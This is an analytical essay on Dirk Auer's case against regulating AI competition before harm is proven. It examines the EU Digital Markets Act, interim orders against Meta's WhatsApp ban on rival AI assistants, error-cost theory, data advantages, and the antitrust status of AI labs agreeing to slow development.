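# Dirk Auer's case against regulating competition in AI before harm is shown

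## Who is Dirk Auer, and what kind of regulation does he oppose?

Dirk Auer is a competition-law scholar who argues that authorities should restrict firms' conduct in artificial intelligence markets only after showing, case by case, that it harms competition. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, prohibits cartels, harmful mergers and the abuse of market power. Auer works at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre in Portland, Oregon. He joined it in October 2018 and became its director of competition policy in January 2022, as the centre announced in *ICLE Names Dirk Auer Director of Competition Policy* (2022). He wrote the longest statement of his views with Geoffrey Manne, ICLE's founder and president.

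Auer is also a guest professor at the University of Liège in Belgium, where he teaches European competition law, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' profile, *Dirk Auer*. He wrote his doctorate at Liège on the "innovation defence", the argument that seemingly anticompetitive conduct also serves innovation. In it, he argues that enforcers should try to ensure that their interventions do not discourage firms from innovating, according to the Liège Competition and Innovation Institute's page, *AUER Dirk*. Most of his later writing about AI starts from the same concern about discouraging innovation.

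On the blog Truth on the Market, Auer and his fellow contributors disclose that ICLE receives or has received general support from companies they write about, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, Intel and Verizon. They give no amounts and say that none of them has ever changed a view for money. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, reports that ICLE gets its funding from individuals, foundations and businesses and does not disclose its donors.

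### Two ways of policing market power

In a 2026 post, Auer discussed the dispute over an Apple rule that barred music-streaming apps from telling iPhone users they could subscribe elsewhere, often for less. The EU has two ways of dealing with such a restriction.

Under ordinary competition law, an authority acts after the event, or *ex post*. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant firm from abusing its position, but dominance itself is lawful. The European Commission's *Antitrust procedures in abuse of dominance* (2021) explains that officials must first define the market, because a firm can only be dominant in a particular market, and then establish that the firm is dominant there. Defining the market can mean asking, for example, whether iPhone owners can get apps anywhere else. The officials must then show that the conduct was an abuse, hear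 the firm's defence and issue a decision that the firm can challenge in court. The Commission found that Apple had committed an abuse and fined it €1.84 billion, and Apple took the case to the EU's General Court.

Under *ex ante* rules, the legislature decides in advance which practices to ban and which firms the ban covers. The EU's *ex ante* rules, for example, require the operator of a designated app store to let developers tell customers about offers elsewhere. To enforce this requirement, an official has to check whether the firm runs such a store and whether it let developers do so. The official does not have to determine whether the restriction raised prices or kept a rival out.

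That second duty comes from the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, whose stated purpose is to keep digital markets "contestable and fair" where gatekeepers are present. A gatekeeper is a firm whose platform many businesses depend on to reach their customers. *Regulating artificial intelligence*, an analysis by the law firm Hausfeld, lists the ten kinds of "core platform service" the law covers: online marketplaces and other intermediaries, search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising.

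Article 3 identifies gatekeepers largely by size. It presumes that a firm is a gatekeeper if it meets both financial and user thresholds. The firm must have had annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and must provide the same core platform service in at least three member states. It must also have had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years. A firm above these thresholds can argue that it is not a gatekeeper, but it bears the burden of proof. By early 2026 the Commission had designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

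Articles 5 to 7 set out the duties. The rules in Article 5 apply as written, and include the rule on telling customers about other offers and a ban on combining personal data across services without consent. The Commission can spell out the duties in Article 6 in more detail for a given firm. For example, gatekeepers must not rank their own services above rivals' ("self-preferencing"), and must give rival search engines access to certain search data. Article 7 requires large messaging services to work with smaller ones that ask for it. A firm that breaches these duties can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, and up to 20% if it repeats the offence. According to the recital that Hausfeld quotes, the duties apply "independently from the actual, potential or presumed effects" of the gatekeeper's conduct. Auer mainly objects to this clause.

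AI is not on the DMA's list of core platform services. The DMA can still apply to it if a gatekeeper builds AI into a listed service such as search, or if a chatbot counts as a "virtual assistant", which lawyers dispute. When the Commission opened two AI cases in December 2025, against Meta and Google, it used Article 102 even though it had already designated both firms as gatekeepers. Much of the European action that Auer now attacks has therefore been taken under the kind of law he says he prefers.

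This is possible partly because of interim measures, which are temporary orders that an authority imposes while its investigation is still open. They are part of ordinary competition law, but they bind a firm before the authority has proved its case. The Commission must find an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent need to prevent serious and irreparable harm to competition, according to *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). In June 2026 it ordered Meta to readmit rival AI assistants to WhatsApp. It had used the power only once before under the current regulation, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

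### "We cannot let this happen in AI"

Auer is responding to a widely shared view that competition authorities stood by while a few companies took over search, social media and app distribution, and brought cases only when there was little competition left to protect. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's executive vice-president for competition, said in her *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that slow action in the past might have let dominant firms become so entrenched that nobody could challenge them. "We cannot let this happen in AI," she added. Her predecessor, Margrethe Vestager, had made the same comparison between AI and digital platforms in a post on X, according to PYMNTS's *EU Antitrust Chief Margrethe Vestager Says AI Needs 'Vibrant Competition'*.

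Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned that AI could overwhelmingly benefit a handful of powerful firms (Fortune, 2023). Tennessee Attorney General Skrmetti and Frazier note that the social media giants bought up their young competitors, and fear that passive regulators will let the same thing happen in AI. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the technology industry, told European regulators that generative AI was spreading faster than earlier technologies and that "ex-post action will come too late and is unlikely to be effective".

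The reason for these warnings is that some markets tip. Past a certain point, users gather on one service because the other users are there, and the market becomes hard to reopen. A committee at the University of Chicago's Stigler Center pointed out in 2019 that a firm that won such a market unlawfully could stop the illegal conduct and still keep its monopoly. Manne and Auer (2021), in *Antitrust Dystopia and Antitrust Nostalgia*, quote this passage to dispute the remedies the committee drew from it. If the committee is right about tipping, a correct decision achieves little if it comes late.

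Whether the lesson from search applies to AI is a separate question. The academic paper *Regulating competition in generative AI* divides it into three: whether the market is heading for a few ecosystems under dominant platforms, when to act, and whether existing competition law is enough. Someone can accept the whole story about search and still be unsure about all three. Not everyone who wants early action wants new rules. In the same submission, the AI Now Institute asks for early and firm use of existing competition law.

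### What Auer holds, and what he concedes

Auer believes an authority should act against a firm when it can show that specific conduct harms competition, and thereby consumers, but should not act on a forecast of harm. This position does not depend on AI markets being competitive today or remaining so.

Manne and Auer make fairly large concessions. They accept that digital platforms can slow innovation and that authorities should sometimes intervene in digital markets. They ask authorities to "focus on behavior that clearly harms consumer welfare" and to keep the existing thresholds for enforcement. They also describe, with approval, a legal tradition that allows courts to presume harm once they know a practice well enough. Auer himself used such a presumption in a 2026 post. The heads of leading AI companies had proposed to agree on how fast to advance, and he replied that such an arrangement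 is a cartel under antitrust law. So he doesn't object to applying competition law to AI, and the harder question is how much experience with a practice is enough to justify a general ban. A defender of the DMA could say that Europe had enough experience with self-preferencing, the practice at issue in the Commission's 2017 Google Shopping decision, but Manne and Auer think that decision was wrong.

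### The argument in its texts

The 2021 article gives the fullest account of why Auer distrusts forecasts. Manne and Auer use "antitrust dystopia" for the tendency to claim that new business conduct will have unprecedented anticompetitive effects, on the grounds that this time is different. "Antitrust nostalgia" is the assumption that because an older practice seemed to serve competition, changing it must do harm. They think both reflect a habit that the economist Ronald Coase described, in which economists look for a monopoly explanation when they meet a business practice they do not understand.

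They find the first tendency in predictions that large platforms will stifle innovation or endanger democracy. They reply that such predictions leave out the benefits. The network effects that concentrate a market also make the service better for its users, who gain from being in one place, so splitting users across platforms could leave them worse off than a monopoly would. They argue that nostalgia is also built into the law's own tools. Officials who define markets by existing products will class Google as a search engine and Amazon as a retailer, although by 2020 more than two thirds of product searches took place on Amazon. An authority that wants to "restore" competition also has to choose between the state before the offence and the state that would exist today without it, which nobody can observe.

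Manne and Auer argue that these habits of mind become policy through the demand to shift the burden of proof onto firms. They connect this demand to the precautionary principle, the idea that one should act against a feared harm before there is evidence of it. They borrow the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where one knows the probabilities, and uncertainty, where one does not. Under risk, they consider ordinary cost-benefit analysis sufficient. Under uncertainty, they assume for the sake of argument that precaution makes sense where there is a credible danger of total ruin, but they see no such danger in digital markets. They also think that making firms prove their innocence would go wrong in a predictable way, because firms often find a good practice by trial and error and cannot explain why it works.

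The characterisation is open to doubt. On this point, Manne and Auer quote most from a 2019 report that Jacques Crémer, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and Heike Schweitzer wrote for the Commission. It proposes a different burden of proof in highly concentrated markets with strong network effects, on the ground that those markets will not easily correct a mistake. This argument compares error costs, the losses from wrong decisions in either direction. It does not rest on fear of ruin, so showing that no catastrophe looms does not answer it.

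Manne and Auer then turn to data, the supposed source of lasting dominance. They argue that because data is information, one firm's use of it does not use it up. Google and Facebook can both know a person's birthday, for example. They add that each additional piece of data is worth less than the last, and that most successful platforms entered their markets with hardly any. The argument works reasonably well for consumer data in 2021, but it carries over less easily to the chips on which AI depends, since two firms cannot run different jobs on the same processor at the same moment.

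Manne and Auer's main historical evidence is Microsoft. Around 2000, critics feared that the company would use its hold on desktop computers to dominate the internet. Instead, software developers moved to the web and users moved to smartphones. Bill Gates has blamed the antitrust case for distracting Microsoft from mobile phones, but Manne and Auer answer that the remedies were weak and that other large firms that faced no such case also failed at phones. They add that if antitrust enforcement did stop Microsoft, existing law was strong enough and needs no reform. That is a good argument against new legislation but a poor one for leaving firms alone, because it assumes that a prosecution kept the market open.

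Microsoft is also a single case, and Manne and Auer call the evidence from it anecdotal. Their broader claim, that pessimists habitually overestimate the danger, rests on selected examples, and they don't count how often such warnings came true. One example is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that predicted collapse within a hundred years if trends continued. Only half that time had passed when they called the prediction wrong, and they grant that the report may deserve some credit for the environmental movements that followed.

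A year later, after the draft DMA had become law, Auer used a different metaphor. In Philip K. Dick's novella *The Minority Report*, the police imprison people for murders that three seers predict, until it emerges that the seers often disagree. Auer (2022), in *Antitrust's Uncertain Future Roundup*, likens this "precrime" to the DMA and to a similar bill then before the US Congress, under which "firms would be punished for behavior that has not yet transpired" or that nobody has proved harmful to consumers. He allows that this would be acceptable if the harm were certain, but says that here, too, predictions of harm are disputed.

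He takes them from a symposium his blog had just held. He suggests that a ban on self-preferencing might have stopped Google from buying Android and left less competition in mobile phones. Other contributors expected forced data-sharing to discourage firms from producing valuable data, or predicted years of litigation over vague terms. One imagined a software engineer in Helsinki who is barred from favouring well-rated hotels in a search tool because the tourism board that rates them is an investor. Auer concludes that people who expect only benefits from regulation are comparing real markets with ideal regulation.

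The analogy fits only in part. Dick's prisoners have done nothing, whereas a gatekeeper is fined only for doing something the law already prohibited. Like a speed limit, the DMA does not require proof of the conduct's effect, so only the second half of Auer's sentence fits. The minority reports are also weak evidence, since several are satire or fiction. They do establish that a rule of this kind can have costs, which is enough to support his call for a "more calibrated approach", but the post does not try to estimate how large those costs are.

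ICLE made the argument in its responses to consultations on AI competition in 2024 and to the Commission's review of the DMA in 2025. The posts of 2026 apply it to individual decisions. In June of that year, *Act First, Learn Later*, which appears among Auer's posts, objected that agencies on four continents had moved to reshape AI products, mostly "before anyone has shown, in a final appealable decision," that the conduct harms competition. Since 2022, the target has widened to include interim measures, which are part of the ordinary competition law he otherwise defends. Read strictly, his test would rule out all interim measures, because they exist to hold things in place until there is a final decision.

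## Why does he think acting early costs more than waiting?

Auer's distrust of orders issued before a final decision rests on an argument that Frank Easterbrook, a University of Chicago law professor who later became a federal judge, made in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984). Easterbrook reasoned that judges often cannot tell whether an unfamiliar business practice helps or hurts consumers, so they will make mistakes under any rule. They will sometimes condemn a harmless or useful practice (a false positive) and sometimes allow a harmful one (a false negative). A stricter rule produces more false positives and fewer false negatives, and the sensible aim is to keep the total loss from both kinds of error low.

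Easterbrook thought false positives last longer than false negatives. A monopolist that charges too much attracts rivals, who eventually bring the price down, so the harm from a false negative shrinks with time. No similar process corrects a false positive, because a court's ruling is a precedent and other firms have to drop the condemned practice too, however useful it would have been to their customers. Easterbrook admitted that rivals might take a long time to arrive. He still wanted courts to lean towards allowing conduct, and he proposed a series of screens, such as proof of market power, that a plaintiff should clear before a court examines the conduct in detail.

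### The trade-off in numbers

The reasoning fits into a short formula. Let *p* be the chance that the conduct is harmful, *H* the loss from allowing harmful conduct, and *B* the loss from banning benign conduct. An authority that intervenes risks losing *B*, with probability 1 − *p*. An authority that leaves the firm alone risks losing *H*, with probability *p*. Intervening has the lower expected cost when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to:

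*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

The right-hand side is how sure the authority should be before it acts. If *B* is 60 and *H* is 40, to use invented numbers, the threshold is 0.6, so the authority should act only if it thinks harm is more than 60% likely. If the market tips, so that the harm lasts for years and *H* rises to 240, the threshold falls to 0.2. If *H* instead stays at 40 but a court would soon lift a mistaken order, so that *B* is only 20, the threshold is one third.

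Easterbrook in effect claims that *B* is usually large and *H* usually small. Someone who believes the opposite can use the same formula to defend early action, so it is possible to accept the framework and reject Auer's conclusion.

An authority can also investigate before deciding whether to intervene. Suppose *p* is 0.5, *B* is 60 and *H* is 40. Intervening now has an expected loss of 30, and leaving the firm alone for good has an expected loss of 20. If a year's investigation would settle the question, and harmful conduct would do damage of 10 in the meantime, waiting has an expected loss of only 5. This is the strongest case for Auer's position. But if the market tips during the year, the finding comes too late to undo a harm of 240, and waiting has an expected loss of 120, compared with 30 for intervening at once.

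### The WhatsApp orders

The June 2026 post *Act First, Learn Later* applies this reasoning to AI. It objects that interim measures and *ex ante* mandates "front-load the costs of being wrong", as the International Center for Law & Economics put it. An innocent firm bears the cost of a mistaken order from the start, instead of only after a full investigation. The post covers several disputes, including one over a British rule on how Google may use publishers' content in its AI summaries, but its main example is WhatsApp.

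Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API, and AI companies used it to let people talk to their assistants inside the app. In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, barred general-purpose AI assistants other than its own. The ban applied immediately to new companies and from 15 January 2026 to those already using the interface, according to TLT's *AI chatbots and competition law*. Other businesses, such as online travel agents, could still use the interface.

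Italy's competition authority acted first. In November it added the new terms to its existing investigation of Meta, and in December it imposed an interim order, before the ban reached existing providers. After hearing Meta, it found that the conduct appeared to be an abuse (AGCM, 2025).

In January the Brazilian authority, CADE, ordered Meta to suspend the new terms. Meta appealed within the agency. According to CADE, it argued that chatbots could overload its systems and that AI developers did not depend on WhatsApp to compete, but the order stood. Gomes (2026), one of the commissioners who heard the appeal, explained that before deciding the merits, the agency checks only that the case is plausible and that delay would be dangerous. A federal court suspended the order, then reinstated it after a closer look. When CADE began fining Meta R$250,000 (about $50,000) a day for failing to comply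 properly, the Federal Court of São Paulo suspended the fine and sent the parties to conciliation.

The European Commission told Meta in February that it might need interim measures. In March Meta readmitted rival chatbots to WhatsApp for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent to banning them. According to Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, Ribera said rivals could not afford to keep paying the fee, but gave no further details. On 5 June the Turkish Competition Authority announced a similar order in *It was Decided to Initiate an Investigation and Impose an Interim Measure* (2026). Four days later the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the free access that rivals had before October. Italy had just closed its own case in deference to the Commission.

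The Commission's reasons closely match the terms of the formula. It argued that *H* is large because smaller companies can still challenge the incumbents at this stage of the market and may not get another chance. Ribera warned that the market "could have tipped" by the end of an ordinary investigation. She also argued that *B* is small because Meta only has to return to what it did voluntarily until January and does not have to build anything. In the full decision, published in October 2026, the Commission rejects Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified shutting them out and that the fee had restored real access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

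Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would now use for free a product that European businesses pay for. ICLE's *Brazil, Bots, and the Price of Free* accepts that the Brazilian authority's case for Meta's dominance is fairly firm. It objects instead to the authority's theory of harm, arguing that the theory depends on assumptions about AI markets that the evidence is unlikely to support. This disagreement is narrower than the June post suggests. It concerns *p* and *H* in one market, and it would remain if the authority had waited for a final decision.

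The point about front-loading also applies to both kinds of mistake. If the Commission is wrong to impose the order, Meta bears the loss while it lasts. The excluded companies bear the loss over the same period if an authority wrongly declines to act, and a start-up may not survive to see the final decision. The post is right about when the loss occurs, but timing alone does not show which loss is greater.

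Even so, *B* is probably larger than Ribera allows. The order can last until June 2029, and three years is a long time in a market that the Commission itself says is developing exceptionally fast. Less visibly, the order may discourage companies from opening an interface voluntarily, as Meta did, if they expect to be unable to close it later.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* argues that, in the main case, the Commission will have to show that rivals cannot do without the interface and that closing it eliminates effective competition. That is hard to show for assistants that also have their own websites or apps. But the EU's Court of Justice relaxed this requirement in its 2025 *Android Auto* ruling for platforms that a dominant firm built for others to use. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim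 Measures* presents Meta's ban as refusing access to such a platform. The Commission evidently agrees, since it describes the interface as "developed for and previously open to third parties".

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May, and such a challenge has succeeded before. In 2001 the Commission ordered IMS Health, a supplier of pharmaceutical sales data, to license a data structure to its rivals. The court suspended the order within months because the legal reasoning was open to serious doubt and the harm was not irreparable, and the Commission later withdrew it. That defeat probably explains why the Commission then left the power unused for nearly two decades, as Houthoff's *A rare show of force* suggests. This history partly supports Auer's case, because an authority acted early and got it wrong. But the court corrected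 the mistake quickly, which makes *B* small.

### Do markets correct mistakes faster than courts?

The best-known reply to Easterbrook comes from Jonathan Baker, a law professor and former chief economist at two US agencies. In *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis* (2015), he accepted the framework but disputed conservatives' factual assumptions. He argued that they overstate how common and costly false positives are and understate both for false negatives. In particular, he said they assume that new entrants will discipline a dominant firm, when entry often fails to do so. The objection is strongest when a firm is accused of excluding rivals, because those rivals can't be relied on to end the exclusion.

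The claim about precedent is also weak, because a mistaken acquittal sets a precedent too, and other firms can rely on it to copy the harmful practice. American courts have reversed some bans quickly and others slowly. In 1967 the Supreme Court outlawed certain limits on where dealers could sell, and it reversed itself ten years later, but its ban on minimum resale prices lasted from 1911 to 2007. If that ban was a mistake, as many economists think, it is an example of the lasting error Easterbrook feared.

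His argument applies less well to a European interim order. He was writing about American courts, whose rulings bind lower courts across the country and expose defendants to private suits for triple damages. The Commission's order binds one company, expires by a fixed date and does not settle whether the conduct was lawful. His argument applies better to *ex ante* rules, because they cover several companies and have no end date.

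In the cases that worry Auer's opponents, markets have been slow to correct themselves and authorities have been slow to act. Bill Baer, who headed the US Justice Department's antitrust division, and Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission, have argued in a Brookings Institution article that enforcement comes late. For example, the European Commission opened the Google Shopping case in 2010, reached a decision in 2017 and won the last appeal in 2024. Such delays undermine the assumption that an authority can wait for certainty and still put things right, though they don't prove that the conduct was harmful.

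Manne and Auer would limit precaution to threats of total ruin, but there is also a case for it when the stakes are ordinary. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made that case in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), a paper about whether to develop wild land. They showed that if one choice is irreversible and better information is coming, a decision-maker should give extra weight to the choice that can be undone. The value of information, which seemed to favour waiting, therefore favours whichever course keeps the options open. In the WhatsApp case, that course could well be the order, because the Commission can lift it later but cannot revive companies that have left the market. PYMNTS's *Interim Measures in Unilateral Conduct Cases* describes the same fear and reports calls to make such orders easier to obtain.

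Auer could counter this argument by pointing out that products companies would have launched without a rule may also be lost for good, and that nobody can observe them. If regulating too early and regulating too late are both partly irreversible mistakes, the Arrow and Fisher result does not settle whether to act early or wait.

Blocked mergers are one of the few settings where outsiders can see what follows an intervention. Critics of strict merger control often cite iRobot, the American maker of robot vacuum cleaners. Amazon agreed to buy it in 2022 but dropped the deal in January 2024 after the Commission objected. iRobot cut about a third of its staff and filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, with a plan to hand the company to its Chinese manufacturer. The case shows that a decision meant to protect competition can leave a competitor weaker, but not how often this happens, and iRobot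 was already losing money when the deal collapsed. The case is also weak evidence about rules on conduct, because stopping a merger usually ends the deal for good, whereas an authority can amend or lift an order to share an interface. But a general rule on conduct can affect many firms at once, so a mistake may spread further.

The likelihood of harm also depends on the practice. In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) concluded that partnerships between large platforms and independent AI developers most likely reflect an efficient division of labour, in which the platforms supply money and computing power and the developers build models and applications. One of Auer's co-authors endorses Barnett's warning in ICLE's *Don’t Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*. Barnett gives a good reason to set *p* low for a partnership in which each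 side gains something it lacks, but his finding has little bearing on a dominant firm that cuts rivals off from a service they were already using.

Other scholars have used error costs to argue for stricter law. Companies that match each other's prices without any agreement generally act lawfully, even when customers pay as much as they would under a cartel. Sethi (2026) writes in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that the law tolerates this because no rule could stop it without also deterring efficient behaviour. Sethi argues that this justification fails when algorithms set the prices, so the law can apply to such pricing. Fisher (2025) likewise thinks that pricing software should make people reconsider how well markets correct themselves and how much harm false negatives do.

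### An agreement to slow down

Auer himself wants to stop AI companies from agreeing to slow down together, without waiting for harm. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a plan for slowing the development of advanced AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also called for a slower pace. Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that each company could slow down alone, but competition pushes them to keep going, so the proposals depend on the companies acting together and to some extent on government regulation. In *Move Slow and Collude*, Auer called the plan's resemblance to a cartel its "central problem".

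Under competition law, some agreements between rivals are illegal even without proof of their effects. In the United States, courts treat price-fixing and agreements to restrict output as illegal *per se* (in themselves). EU law has a similar category of restrictions "by object", and Article 101 of the EU treaty mentions agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. The Commission did not have to show how the agreement had affected the market.

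Error costs explain why Auer can condemn cartels outright and still demand proof of harm elsewhere. Courts have seen many cartels and have found that they nearly always hurt customers and rarely bring benefits that the members could not get otherwise. In the formula, *p* is close to 1 and *B* is close to 0, so proving the harm in each case would add expense and change few outcomes. An ICLE white paper argues that the DMA raises error costs by removing the analysis of effects and the efficiency defence. The American rule against cartels also removes both, but long experience with cartels justifies it.

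It is less clear that anyone has such experience with AI developers who slow down for safety. A promise to release less, or later, looks like a familiar limit on output, and American courts are wary of safety as an excuse. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. Yet the purpose and possible benefits of a slowdown are unusual, and Manne and Auer warn against seeing monopoly in every unfamiliar practice.

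Some critics of the large technology companies are on Auer's side over the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law, while one writer who shares his market-oriented outlook is more lenient about cooperation between rivals. The critics are Hanley and Rao (2026), who in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* call the request a ruse. The more lenient writer is Alden Abbott. Writing for the Mercatus Center in April 2026, before Amodei's plan appeared, he argued that the central question is whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers, and that rivals may formally coordinate without hurting them. Abbott's approach is closer to the test Auer applies to everything else.

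Mistakenly banning safety cooperation between AI laboratories could also do great harm. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing and shared information could reduce catastrophic risks, and that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter laboratories even from plainly useful cooperation. According to an analysis in Lawfare, uncertainty about antitrust law discourages safety work between laboratories, and policymakers could protect that work more clearly. If Felstead is right about the benefits, *B* is enormous and the threshold for banning such cooperation approaches 1. Manne and Auer accept the danger of ruin as a ground for precaution, and this is the one dispute in which people allege that danger. Here, precaution could mean allowing the agreement. Auer's best answer would be that a legislature can order a slowdown or exempt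 one from antitrust law, so a ban on private deals need not sacrifice the benefit, though this depends on the legislature acting in time.

Much depends on what the companies agree to. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law is already enough to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from sham cooperation. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026) points out that private bodies already set standards in advance for building materials and electrical products, which would be hard to explain if enforcement after the fact were enough. American courts usually weigh the effects of such standards before condemning them. A bare agreement on release dates looks enough like a limit on output for Auer's presumption to apply, but an agreement to hold back models that fail a common safety test looks more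 like a building code, and under his own standard someone would have to show that it is harmful.

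## Do fast-changing AI markets make early rules self-defeating?

Auer thinks the short history of AI markets counts against early rules. In March 2024, responding to a European Commission consultation on generative AI, Manne and Auer (2024) argued in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* that regulators had expected the wrong winners. Google, Meta and Amazon held enormous amounts of data and had worked on AI for a decade, yet the early successes included OpenAI, Anthropic and the image generator Midjourney, young companies with no large platform. Manne and Auer concluded that the rapid growth of newcomers is a sign of intense competition and not a reason to intervene. ICLE's article *From Data Myths to Data Reality* makes the same case, mostly in the same words.

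### Does the company with the most data win?

Both texts respond to a fear of data-network effects. A service with many users collects a lot of data, uses it to improve and so attracts more users, until newcomers cannot catch up. Authorities have acted on this fear. For example, the Commission let Google buy the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit only if Google kept Fitbit's data out of its advertising business.

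Manne and Auer find little evidence for the theory. *From Data Myths to Data Reality* points out that the Furman Report, a 2019 review for the British government, cited only two empirical studies on data advantages, and that they contradicted each other. Manne and Auer also object to the theory itself. Companies use data to improve their products, so treating data as a barrier to entry comes close to treating good products as one.

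They end with five "key takeaways", which are lessons about data more than recommendations to policymakers:

- The benefits of data shrink beyond a certain point, so having enough matters more than having the most.
- A company's ability to generate valuable information does not depend on how many users it has or how much data it already holds.
- The most important datasets are not always private.
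- Engineering decisions and technical advances matter far more than the amount of data.
- How a company uses data matters more than what data it has.

The examples behind these lessons vary in quality. Uber and Lyft had no customer data when they took on taxi companies that did, and TikTok grew despite Instagram's much larger user base. These are good examples of newcomers overcoming a data disadvantage. But Manne and Auer cite GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems, to show that OpenAI relies largely on public data. The collection is large enough to test or improve a model's arithmetic, but far too small to train a large language model from scratch.

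A US court soon took a different view of data in search, where the argument began. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly, finding that user data improves search results and that Google's deals to be the default search engine kept rivals from getting enough of it. The ruling is evidence that data can matter a great deal in some markets, though this may not be true of generative AI.

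OpenAI's success does show that a large stock of existing data was not decisive in generative AI. But the feedback loop also uses data from a product's own users. In April 2023 ChatGPT had 206.7 million unique visitors, compared with 19.5 million for Google's chatbot, Bard. Under that theory, OpenAI should then have pulled away from Google. It did not, and by 2025 ICLE listed Gemini, Bard's successor, alongside ChatGPT and Claude among the most successful services. Google's recovery supports Manne and Auer's argument better than the evidence they used. It isn't conclusive, because other assets, such as Google's own chips and its control of Android phones, may have helped it catch up.

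### Can a law list "AI" as a service?

The Commission's review of the DMA raised the question of whether AI should become a core platform service. ICLE advised against it in 2025, partly because AI covers many different products. Software that reads X-rays does not compete with a model that predicts how proteins fold, and ICLE thinks a category containing both would be no more helpful than "food markets".

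ICLE also thought it too early to list a narrower group of services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It relied on the economist David Teece, who described how companies in a young industry try out competing designs until, in a later "paradigmatic" stage, one design becomes standard. ICLE argued that generative AI had not reached the later stage, so rigid duties could stop developers from exploring other features and designs. *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous ‘Taxonomy Trap’* (Peters, 2026) reports that a study promoted in June 2026 by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, also favours existing competition law.

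The point about variety is correct, but it does not undermine the more careful proposals. Tech Policy Press' *Will the EU Designate AI Under the Digital Markets Act?* discusses adding only chatbots and image generators to the DMA's list of services. It reports that the legal scholar Ayse Gizem Yaşar and her co-authors argue that the market favours companies with a head start and the most computing power. They want generative AI on the list because the DMA cannot otherwise regulate a powerful AI company, such as OpenAI, that offers no other listed service.

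The objection about timing is more serious, but the rest of Teece's theory weakens it. In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), he argued that once a standard design emerges, the profits often go to whoever owns the assets needed to sell it on a large scale, such as factories and distribution networks. One of his examples is EMI, which invented the CT scanner, lost its lead to competitors and left the business within a decade. If AI develops in the same way, a regulator who waits for the paradigmatic stage will act just as the advantage passes to the companies that control phones and data centres. Manne and Auer acknowledge that the large platforms' existing services could become an advantage when the market turns to "issues of monetization and scale".

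ICLE has become less confident about waiting. In 2025 it wrote that the leaders in AI could hardly be called gatekeepers. Its 2026 white paper on AI agents, *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, warns that early rules could discourage experiments, but also that new gatekeepers could become entrenched if policymakers wait too long. The paper accepts that the DMA's own logic supports extending the law to new AI companies, but it prefers a separate framework for AI and advises policymakers to "act early, but not too early". That advice is sensible but hard to apply, because the paper doesn't explain how an authority would recognise the right moment.

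### Who gains when the law restrains Google?

Manne and Auer also argue that early intervention could protect AI's current leaders. In 2024 OpenAI was building a sizeable lead, and they thought its most serious competition might come from the large platforms. If authorities threatened those platforms whenever they added AI to their products or made a deal with a start-up, OpenAI would face less competition. They make this argument cautiously, writing that there is "at least a case to be made" for it.

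Auer's 2024 argument does not rest on the common claim that rules entrench large companies because they can afford to comply and small ones cannot. Manne and Auer come closest to it when they remark that EU data-protection law may weaken competition by making data harder to collect. ICLE's 2025 response criticizes compliance costs, but it mainly discusses companies that are, or might become, gatekeepers. The claim would fit the DMA poorly anyway, because the law's thresholds exempt small companies. It is more relevant to laws that bind every AI developer.

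Whether a rule shields OpenAI depends on what the rule forbids. A ban on Google offering a chatbot obviously would. A duty to give other assistants the same access to Android as Gemini would only remove an advantage Google gets from controlling the phone's software, and Google could still build a better model. Such a duty could still make Google less willing to develop new Android features. But Gemini has become one of the leading services since Google had to start complying with the DMA in March 2024, so the law did not keep Google out of the market, though Google might have done even better without it.

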